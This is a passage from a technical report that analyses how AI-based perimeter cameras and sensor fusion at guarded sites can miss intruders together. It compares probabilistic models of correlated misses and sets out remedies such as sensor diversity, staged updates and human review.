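The rising sequence suits a shared detector better. In the handbook's version, a camera is no more likely to miss after three others have missed than after one has, but in the blind-spot example the chance rises with every miss.

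Durán and Wyss's method is a limited precedent for including dependence in path analysis. They did not propose it for perimeter sensors. They wrote that "current methods are adequate for abrupt theft scenarios", and an intruder who crosses a fence and runs fits that description. Their formulas describe people repeating a task, and nobody seems to have tested the formulas on cameras.

### A miss probability that follows a beta distribution

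The difficulty function offers another route. If the miss probability θ varies from one intrusion to the next, an analyst can choose a distribution for it and calculate the average of θⁿ. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta distribution for separately written programs. It has nothing to do with the beta-factor model apart from the name. It covers the values from 0 to 1, and two parameters, a and b, set its shape. If the misses are conditionally independent given θ, then

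P(all n miss) = Π(j = 0 … n−1) (a + j) / (a + b + j)

The analyst chooses a and b to match the average miss probability, q = a/(a + b), and the correlation between the misses of any two cameras, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. The first camera misses with probability 0.1. If it misses, the second misses with probability 0.19. If both miss, the third misses with probability 0.264, and if all three miss, the fourth misses with probability 0.325. The product of these, 0.0016, is the probability that all four cameras miss. If q stays at 0.1 but the correlation is 0.3, that probability is 0.012.

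The image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested had correlations from about 0.25 to 0.74, which would put the joint miss probability on the invented path between 0.008 and 0.060. That range is wide, and applying it to security cameras means relying on results from toy images.

An estimate can use the right correlation and still be wrong if it assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of difficulty across intrusions. In the blind-spot example, misses by any two cameras have a correlation of 0.47. A beta distribution with that correlation gives a probability of 0.027 that all the cameras miss an intrusion, about half the true figure of 0.050. The beta distribution spreads difficulty smoothly, so it includes too few intrusions that every camera is certain to miss.

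### Running EASI once for each set of conditions

If the analyst knows which conditions make detection harder, there is no need to assume a distribution. The analyst lists the conditions, estimates the share of intrusions that will happen in each, runs EASI separately for each and averages the results:

P(I) = Σ wₛ × P(I | s)

Here wₛ is the share of intrusions that happen under conditions s. Suppose 10% of intrusions on the invented path happen in fog, where each camera misses 55% of them, and the rest happen in clear weather, where each camera misses 5%.

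| Conditions | Share of intrusions | Each camera misses | All four miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.05 | 0.000006 |
| Fog | 10% | 0.55 | 0.092 |
| Average of the two results | | | 0.0092 |
| One run with the average miss probability | | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

Averaging the detection probabilities first gives the estimate in the last row, which is about 90 times too low. Nearly all the joint misses happen in fog, but averaging first treats every night as an ordinary night on which the cameras perform slightly worse than usual.

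Separate runs can also include other effects of the weather. Suppose the guards need six minutes in fog instead of four. An alarm at the fourth camera, with five minutes left, then comes too late. If the third camera still leaves enough time, the chance of having no timely alarm in fog rises from 0.092 to 0.55³, or 0.166, and the overall figure rises from 0.0092 to 0.017. A single run with average times and average detection probabilities would leave out this increase because it cannot represent slow guards and poor detection on the same night.

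Dependence can also change which path is weakest. Suppose the site has a second path with two buried sensors, each missing 5% of intrusions independently and in any weather. The probability that both miss the same intrusion is 0.0025. The separate runs give 0.0092 for the camera path, so it is the weaker path. The product rule gives only 0.0001 for the camera path, which would lead the analyst to spend the next budget on the buried sensors instead.

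The weakest path may differ from night to night. If intruders always take the path that is weaker in that night's weather, they face the buried sensors on clear nights and the cameras in fog. Their chance of getting past every timely sensor is then 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.092, or about 0.011, which is higher than for either path alone.

Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, met this problem in a different setting when they estimated how hacking might affect a hypothetical site with three layers of protection. The first method ran EASI with the hacked elements switched off, then combined the result with the chance that the hack would fail. The second multiplied the detection probability and delay of each vulnerable element by the chance that the hack would fail, then ran EASI once. The second method could not show when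 attackers would do better to switch paths. Its estimates were also sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the first method's, so analysts could not treat them as cautious. Gordon and Wyss recommended the first method.

Monte Carlo programs can also include dependence if they draw the conditions once for each simulated attack and set every camera's miss probability to match. In a 2023 master's thesis on a Monte Carlo version of EASI, Ozkutuk recommends judging a site by the lowest results, not the average. That is sensible, but if the program draws each layer's detection probability separately, very few runs will have poor detection at every layer, and even the lowest results will be too high.

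Scenario averaging needs two sets of numbers that sites rarely have: each camera's miss rate in each condition, and the share of intrusions that will happen in each condition. Weather records give the share of nights that are foggy, but not the share of intruders who choose foggy nights. The method also assumes that misses are independent within each condition. An analyst who doubts this can apply a beta factor within each condition. With β = 0.1 in both clear weather and fog, the joint miss rate rises from 0.0092 to 0.016.

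### Recording every camera on the same crossing

A site can measure joint misses directly by having a tester cross the cameras' zones in one run and recording whether each camera detects the tester. Testing the cameras on different days does not show how often they miss together, no matter how many tests are run. The test also needs to continue after the first alarm to show whether the later cameras would have missed.

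Suppose testers make 400 crossings past two cameras, and each camera misses 40.

| | Camera 2 misses | Camera 2 detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Camera 1 detects | 24 | 336 | 360 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 40 × 40 / 400, or 4. The testers observed 16. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the correlation is

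ρ = (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33

To check whether chance could explain the excess, the analyst can use the version of Knight and Leveson's test that Nogueira and colleagues adapted for pairs. If F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of misses and T is the number of crossings, the variance of the joint count under independence is

F₁ × F₂ × (T − F₁) × (T − F₂) / (T² × (T − 1))

The variance here is 3.25, so the standard deviation is 1.80. The excess of 12 is about 6.7 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Yang and Park's formula for the degree of dependence also gives 33%. For two cameras with equal miss rates, d and ρ are the same quantity.

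The test assumes that all crossings are equally hard, as Nogueira and colleagues point out for their own data. Suppose 100 of the crossings took place at night, and each camera missed 36 of those and 4 by day. If misses were independent within the night and day groups, we would expect 13 joint misses, not 4. If all 16 joint misses happened at night, the excess there would be only 1.3 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Darkness would then be enough to explain the dependence, and better lighting might remove most of it.

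The 4% joint miss rate holds in either case, but only if one crossing in four happens at night. If half of real intrusions happen at night, the rate is 8%.

Measurements on the first two cameras don't determine the probability that all four miss, because three models fit those measurements exactly but give different probabilities for four. The beta-factor model, with a β of 0.36, gives 0.036. A beta distribution with the same correlation gives 0.014, and the handbook's graded formula gives 0.0064. Testers would have to record all four cameras to choose between them.

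Even then, 400 crossings can't confirm a very low joint miss rate. If the four cameras never all missed the same crossing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.0075 at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting the product rule's 0.0001 would take about 30,000 crossings without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that, for software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

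Testers also need to spread the crossings over many days, because forty walks on one day sample that day's weather only once.

### The invented path under each method

What analysts of shared detectors most lack is a defensible value for β. The closest published measurement comes from Nagao and Machida, who ran one detector on up to five cameras on a simulated car. Dividing the errors common to all cameras by the first camera's errors gives a rough equivalent of β, which is 0.80 for two cameras, 0.59 for four and 0.50 for five. The beta-factor model fits these results poorly because it predicts a much smaller fall in the common share as cameras are added. The earlier cautions about false detections and closely spaced cameras also apply here.

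A site therefore can't adopt 0.59 as its β. But this figure and the engineers' scores for identical software are well above the 1% to 10% typical of reactor hardware. An analyst who used the hardware range for a shared detector would need evidence that the cameras' different views justify it.

The table gives the probability that all four timely cameras miss. The third column uses assumed values, and the fourth uses values from fitting each method to the 400 crossings.

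| Method | Assumed value | All four miss | Fitted to the two-camera test | What analysts usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Independence | 0.0001 | Test rejects it | Evidence of independence |
| Limits for any dependence | None | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.04 | Nothing, but the range is wide |
| Beta factor | β = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.036 | A measured β for learned detectors |
| Graded formula, handbook | Low, moderate, high | 0.0003, 0.0012, 0.017 | 0.0064 | A basis for choosing the level |
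| Graded formula, Durán and Wyss | Low, moderate, high | 0.0006, 0.0034, 0.038 | 0.018 | The same, and any test on cameras |
| Beta distribution | ρ = 0.1, ρ = 0.3 | 0.0016, 0.012 | 0.014 | The correlation and the shape of the distribution |
| Separate runs for each condition | Fog in 10% of intrusions | 0.0092 | Needs results by condition | Miss rates by condition, and when intruders will come |
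| Total blind spot | 5% of intrusions | 0.050 | 0.036 | The size of the blind spot |

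## What reduces joint misses and what it costs

A fifth useful camera on the invented path would hardly help if it ran the same detector, because the detector would have the same blind spot. A sensor that fails under different conditions could help a great deal. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller worked out how much this kind of difference can help, using programs written by different methods.

A method might be a programming language or a way of testing, and each has its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the chance that a program written by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) is the same for method B. If the teams work separately, one program from each method will both fail on x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

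P(both fail) = E θA × E θB + Cov(θA, θB)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for two cameras under changing conditions. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is Eckhardt and Lee's variance. If the methods differ, and each is strong on the inputs where the other is weak, the covariance can be negative. The programs then fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

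### A camera and a radar

Suppose half of all intrusions happen in fog and half in heavy rain. Suppose also that a camera does badly in fog, a radar does badly in rain, and their misses are independent within each type of weather.

| | Fog | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Radar misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Camera and radar both miss | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
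| Two such cameras both miss | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |

All the sensors have the same average miss rate, so the product rule gives a 1% chance of a joint miss for either pair. Adding the covariance, which is −0.64% for the camera and radar and +0.64% for the two cameras, changes this to 0.36% and 1.64%, so the mixed pair's joint miss rate is less than a quarter of the other's. An intruder also gains nothing by waiting for particular weather against the mixed pair, whereas waiting for fog would double the average chance of a joint miss against two cameras.

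Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for real software. When Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experimental data, they found a positive one for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one only in a rather contrived comparison, based on an experiment with deliberately planted errors. The assumption is easier to justify for sensors, because engineers can often explain why a condition affects one sensor but not the other. A site would still have to test both sensors in both kinds of weather.

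### When only one sensor's weaknesses are known

The second sensor can reduce joint misses without being especially strong where the camera is weak. If the radar missed 10% of intrusions in any weather, it and the camera would both miss the same 1%, which is the product of their miss rates. Littlewood and Miller proved more generally that if one system is equally likely to fail on every input, the two systems fail independently, however much the other's chance of failure varies.

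*The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, including Littlewood, 2004) turned this idea into a bound. It studied a reactor protection system with two channels, only one of which contained software. Engineers had estimated how often the hardware-only channel would fail for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall figure for the software.

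In the worst case, the software fails on exactly those demands that the hardware handles worst. If p is the software's overall failure probability and h_max is the hardware's failure probability on its worst type of demand, then

P(software and hardware both fail) ≤ p × h_max

This bound always holds, but the analyst can lower it if p is larger than the worst type's share of demands. The analyst assigns as many software failures as will fit to the worst type, then to the next worst, until no failures are left. The paper calls this bin-filling.

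The same reasoning applies when nobody can locate a shared detector's blind spot. Suppose the site adds a simple buried sensor to the hypothetical path, early enough along it for the guards to respond. The sensor's miss rate depends on the state of the ground.

| State of the ground | Share of intrusions | Buried sensor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5% | 30% |
| Middling | 15% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% |

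The four cameras together miss about 5% of intrusions. Even if all of those misses happen in the worst ground, where the buried sensor misses 30% of intrusions, the cameras and the sensor will all miss at most 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. If the cameras together missed 10%, only half of those misses would fit in the worst ground, and the rest would have to fall in the middling ground, where the sensor misses 10%. The bound would then be 0.015 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 2%. An analyst who knew only the sensor's average miss rate of 4.6% could not have ruled out a joint miss rate of 4.6% in either case.

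The bound assumes that the cameras and the buried sensor miss independently within each state of the ground. If something else made both more likely to miss, the true figure could be higher. The second sensor should also have little software. Littlewood and colleagues point out that sensors based on different physics have less correlated physical failures, but that this doesn't guarantee the same for design faults in the processing. A radar that passes its signals to a trained model is therefore a poor choice for the hardware-only channel.

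### Which shared cause each remedy removes

Sensors that work on different physical principles from cameras are the broadest remedy, because they can detect people whom no camera could show clearly. Other remedies address narrower causes from the earlier list of what the cameras share.

| Remedy | Shared cause it removes | What may stay shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor using different physics | Conditions that spoil a camera's picture | Processing software, power, network | Equipment and more nuisance alarms |
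| Second model with different training data | Blind spots peculiar to the first model | Fog, darkness, a common pretrained base | More testing, and the model may be weaker |
| Staged update, with the old version still running in some zones | New faults that arrive with an update | Blind spots that both versions have | Two versions to maintain |
| Human review | The model's judgement of the pictures a person looks at | The quality of the picture | Operators' time |

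### A second model

Littlewood and Miller proved that, when one success is enough and the methods (here, detection models) are otherwise equally good, the best design uses them as equally as possible. In the earlier example, running two models with different blind spots on two cameras each cut the joint miss rate to about 0.03%. With one model on three cameras and the other on one, the rate would be 0.26%.

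Finding a model with a different blind spot is harder. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested all 364 possible groups of three from 14 image classifiers of several designs to find which kind of diversity helps most. Under majority vote, most groups did worse than their best member. Averaging the members' scores worked better. Weak members also worsened some votes among AI-written programs. A site avoids this loss by accepting an alarm from any detector.

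Rosales and colleagues also trained groups of identical networks with a penalty for making similar predictions. The penalty did not make the groups more accurate on damaged pictures, such as those crossed by lines or water drops. A different training rule, which rewarded the accuracy of each network as well as that of the group, helped with three of the four kinds of damage. Mixing different designs produced more diversity than the penalty on every measure in the study.

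Choosing a better design for a single model could also help a lot. On pictures with lines across them, the convolutional network ResNet152 was right 40% of the time, while Swin tiny, a transformer less than half its size, was right 55% of the time. On clean pictures, the two were only three points apart. A buyer might therefore gain more from replacing the first model than from adding a second. But the study measured accuracy and did not report how often all three members failed on the same picture.

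A developer with only one dataset can try to train several models that rarely all fail together. The simplest approach that Cohen and colleagues consider is to split the data. If a training run gets an input wrong with probability q, then k models trained on separate random samples all get it wrong with probability q^k. The failures are independent only for a given input, and q varies across inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee's result still applies.

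Splitting also leaves less data for each model. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that assumes some model of the kind being trained would make no errors. If d measures how flexible that kind of model is and n is the amount of data, two models trained on separate halves have an average joint error of at most a constant times d/n. A single model trained on all the data can, in the worst case, have an error of about (d/n) × log(n/d). With 1,000 examples for each unit of d, the logarithm is about 7, so splitting could noticeably reduce joint error.

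A guarded site is unlikely to meet that condition, since no model can find a person in a picture that fog has turned white. In the closest experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on separate photographs, and joint errors rose instead of falling.

Training again on the same data can help with errors that come mostly from the random start of a training run, and Cohen and colleagues calculated how much. Let ρ be the chance that two datasets lead to different answers from the same random start. The chance that k runs all fail on that input is then at most

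(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound for four models is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But training methods with such a low ρ need a lot of data. The paper concludes that splitting the data is usually the better choice in practice.

A site with two vendors must also decide whether to give both of them the recordings of every test intrusion that either detector missed. Sharing the recordings lets both vendors fix the same problem, but it may make their detectors more alike. Salako and Strigini (2013) argue in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that complete isolation may not be the best compromise. Suppose each detector misses 10% of intrusions, and when one misses, the other also misses 30% of the time. Both then miss 3% of intrusions. If sharing the recordings cuts each detector's miss rate to 6% but raises the chance that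 the other also misses to 40%, the joint miss rate falls to 2.4%.

### Updating the cameras in stages

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail where the old one worked. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues observed this in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), using a neural network that classifies computer network sessions as harmless or attacks. They trained it on about 40% of a dataset, then retrained it with another 40% added. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained version misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier one had classified correctly.

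These accuracies imply about 3,900 errors before retraining and 1,700 after. Both versions were wrong on about 900 sessions, or 0.5%, so nearly half of the errors after retraining were new. A system that always used whichever version was right would have nearly halved the new version's error rate. The figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show how many attacks both versions missed.

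Running two versions at a guarded site could give similar protection. In the earlier example, a silent update widened the detector's blind spot from 5% to 10% of intrusions, and the joint miss rose with it. If the site had updated only two of its four cameras, the joint miss would have stayed at about 5%. The site would also lose little by updating only half the cameras with a better version. If an update shrank the blind spot from 5% to 2%, two updated cameras would be enough to lower the joint miss to about 2%.

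Both results depend on the intruder crossing zones that run each version before reaching the critical detection point, so the site would need to alternate versions along its paths. Staged updates also have to cover settings and data files, which CrowdStrike's customers could not hold back in 2024. If the old version has a security flaw, the site may have to replace it everywhere at once.

Bloomfield and colleagues are also concerned that retraining a camera's model could increase the misses it shares with a different type of sensor. The model may happen to detect objects that a lidar, a laser range-finder, misses, and retraining could improve the camera's average performance but lose those detections. They did not test this, but their results do not rule it out. A site that retrains its camera model should therefore repeat the joint test with the other sensors as well as the camera's own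 test.

### What human review can recover

US nuclear plants must check whether each alarm is genuine, according to the NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*. These checks can't catch a joint miss, because it triggers no alarm.

A site could instead have the detector send images it is unsure about to an operator. This would help with people who score just below the threshold, but not with those the model confidently treats as background. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studied this problem in image classifiers and found that many checks based on a network's internal features add little, because the network's confidence score already contains the same information.

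An alternative check combines the confidence score with a measure of how far a picture lies from known examples of its class. It calculates this distance from the part of the features that the main patterns don't explain. The combined score did at least as well as the confidence score alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unfamiliar pictures. Those tests don't show how well such a check would flag a person whom a detector has mistaken for background.

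Operators can also watch live pictures without waiting for an alarm. Suppose an operator watches each camera 5% of the time, at random, and recognises every intruder on the screen. An intruder in the detector's blind spot would then pass all four cameras unseen with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. The joint miss rate would fall from 5% to about 4.1%, a small gain for constant work. Reviewing recordings later can't stop an intruder, but it can find examples for retraining.

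### Deliberate Motion Analytics

Sandia has spent years combining different sensors for nuclear sites. The radar-and-video system in Russell's 2021 report uses the Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) algorithm, which Sandia developed with Management Sciences. DMA can now fuse data from radar, lidar, thermal cameras and video analytics. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) also lists sonar and passive radio receivers.

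Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) distinguishes intruders from natural sources of alarms by how they move. It combines machine learning, Bayesian networks and multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several possible explanations of the sensor data open as new data arrive (Russell, 2023). The algorithm determines when sensors have to agree and when an alarm from one of them is enough, rather than following a rule fixed in advance.

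The published reductions in nuisance alarms are very large:

| Test | Nuisance alarms from the separate sensors | Nuisance alarms from DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, July to December 2015 | over 150,000 | 1 |
| One rainy day at a traditional perimeter | about 5,000 | 0 |
| Desert site, 28 hours | over 150,000 | 0 |
| Rainy season, 15 days | thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | none from rain, less than one a day from birds |

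In another trial, beside a lake, DMA gave no nuisance alarms from weather or waves, but wildlife still caused more nuisance alarms than the US Department of Energy allows. In the 2015 test the system also exceeded the department's detection requirements, which matters because a filter could eliminate nuisance alarms by rejecting everything. But standard detection tests can't show how the algorithm handles a kind of intrusion that nobody thought to include.

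The NRC raised a similar point. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, reports that Sandia discussed its results with the regulator in July 2024. The NRC wanted a vulnerability assessment to find any unacceptable weakness in the algorithm that earlier tests had missed. Sandia planned one for the 2026 fiscal year, with evaluations by several agencies. Sandia also planned to determine whether any problem comes from a sensor or from the algorithm.

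Most of the DMA code was still in development when Russell wrote the plan. Sandia intended to rewrite the code in a more robust programming language and put it through a federal risk-management process before testing its cybersecurity. In April 2026, Sandia staff presented a topical report on DMA at a programme review. At the same meeting, *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) covered the previous four fiscal years' work. The 2026 fiscal year ended in September, and no results of the vulnerability assessment seem to be public.

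Russell expects that fusion will often make up for the limits of a single sensor because the others will still detect the intruder, as in the camera-and-radar example. However, if the same algorithm judges the data in every zone, a flaw in it could cause misses in all of them.

Suppose each of four zones has the hypothetical camera and radar. Without a fusion algorithm, all eight sensors together would miss about two in every ten billion intrusions. If the site then adds an algorithm that wrongly rejects the same 2% of real intrusions in every zone, the joint miss rate is 2%, however good the sensors are.

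A site could limit joint misses by letting one sensor in some zones raise an alarm without going through the algorithm. Those zones would have more nuisance alarms. The site could also roll out updates to the algorithm in stages, as with the cameras' detection model.

Cost is a reason not to keep a separate alarm system as a check. Russell estimated in 2023 slides that a perimeter built around DMA would cost 40% less than a traditional one at a small reactor. A site that kept a separate system would lose some of that saving.

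### More alarms and more testing

When any detector can raise the alarm, operators receive every detector's nuisance alarms. Russell quotes the NRC's design goal, from a regulatory guide, of no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*, a draft revision of that guide, describes one approach that NRC staff accept for meeting the rules. The rules may also change, since the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising them and reducing the burden on plants.

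Suppose one detector gives one nuisance alarm a day in a zone and misses 10% of intrusions. Adding a second detector with the same rates brings the total to between one and two nuisance alarms a day. The total stays near one if the same foxes set off both detectors, and approaches two if each is set off by different things. A detector chosen because it differs from the first is therefore likely to add more alarms than a similar one would.

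The site could return to one false alarm a day by raising both detectors' thresholds, but that would increase misses. If the correlation between the detectors' misses is 0.5, adding the second detector lowers the zone's miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. If the higher thresholds then raise each detector's own miss rate to 14%, the pair's miss rate rises to 8%, which eliminates more than half of the improvement.

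Testing also takes more work, because each model needs many test crossings to confirm a low miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues say the cautious approach after a change is to treat the program as new and count only the tests since then. A site with two models that vendors update regularly would have to restart each model's count whenever that model is updated.

Staff can reduce the extra work of testing two models by using the same footage for both. If the models run in different zones, 400 crossings past single cameras give each model only 200 tests, but staff can record every crossing and run both models on all 400 recordings. They can also run both on ordinary footage and check the cases where only one reports a person. This could uncover misses without staging an intrusion, but not misses that both models share.

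### One good detector or two mediocre ones

A second detector can do best where the first does worst and still reduce joint misses less than another copy of the first would. The invented camera misses 18% of intrusions in fog and 2% in rain. A sensor that misses 15% in fog and 60% in rain has negative covariance with it, yet the two miss together in 1.95% of intrusions. Two of the original cameras miss together in 1.64%.

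Nagao and Machida found something similar with real models. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588. SSD and YOLOv5n together scored 0.473 when a detection by either one counted. The best of the 21 pairs scored 0.591, barely more than RetinaNet alone. This measure would understate the value of the pairs to a site that cared much more about misses than about false detections.

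For one zone, the choice depends on how strongly the two detectors' misses correlate. The table compares pairs of equally good detectors with a single detector that misses 10%.

| Correlation between misses | Two detectors that each miss 20% | Two detectors that each miss 15% | One detector that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 8.6% | 10% |
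| 0.74 | 15.8% | 11.7% | 10% |

The single detector has a lower miss rate than the 20% pair when the correlation is above 0.375, and than the 15% pair when it is above about 0.61. Both values are within the range that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for image classifiers, so a buyer can't tell which option misses less without testing the pair. The single detector also produces only one set of nuisance alarms.

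The answer can be different over a whole path. Suppose a good detector misses 7% of intrusions at each camera, including a blind spot of 5% that it misses at every camera. If all four cameras run it, the joint miss is 5%. Now suppose two mediocre models each miss 20%, including a blind spot of 8%, and each runs on two of the cameras. If their blind spots don't overlap, the joint miss is only 0.3%, even though each camera misses more on its own. If half of each blind spot overlaps with the other, the joint miss is 4.2%, slightly better than with the good detector. If the blind spots are identical, the joint miss is 8%, and the good detector is the better choice.
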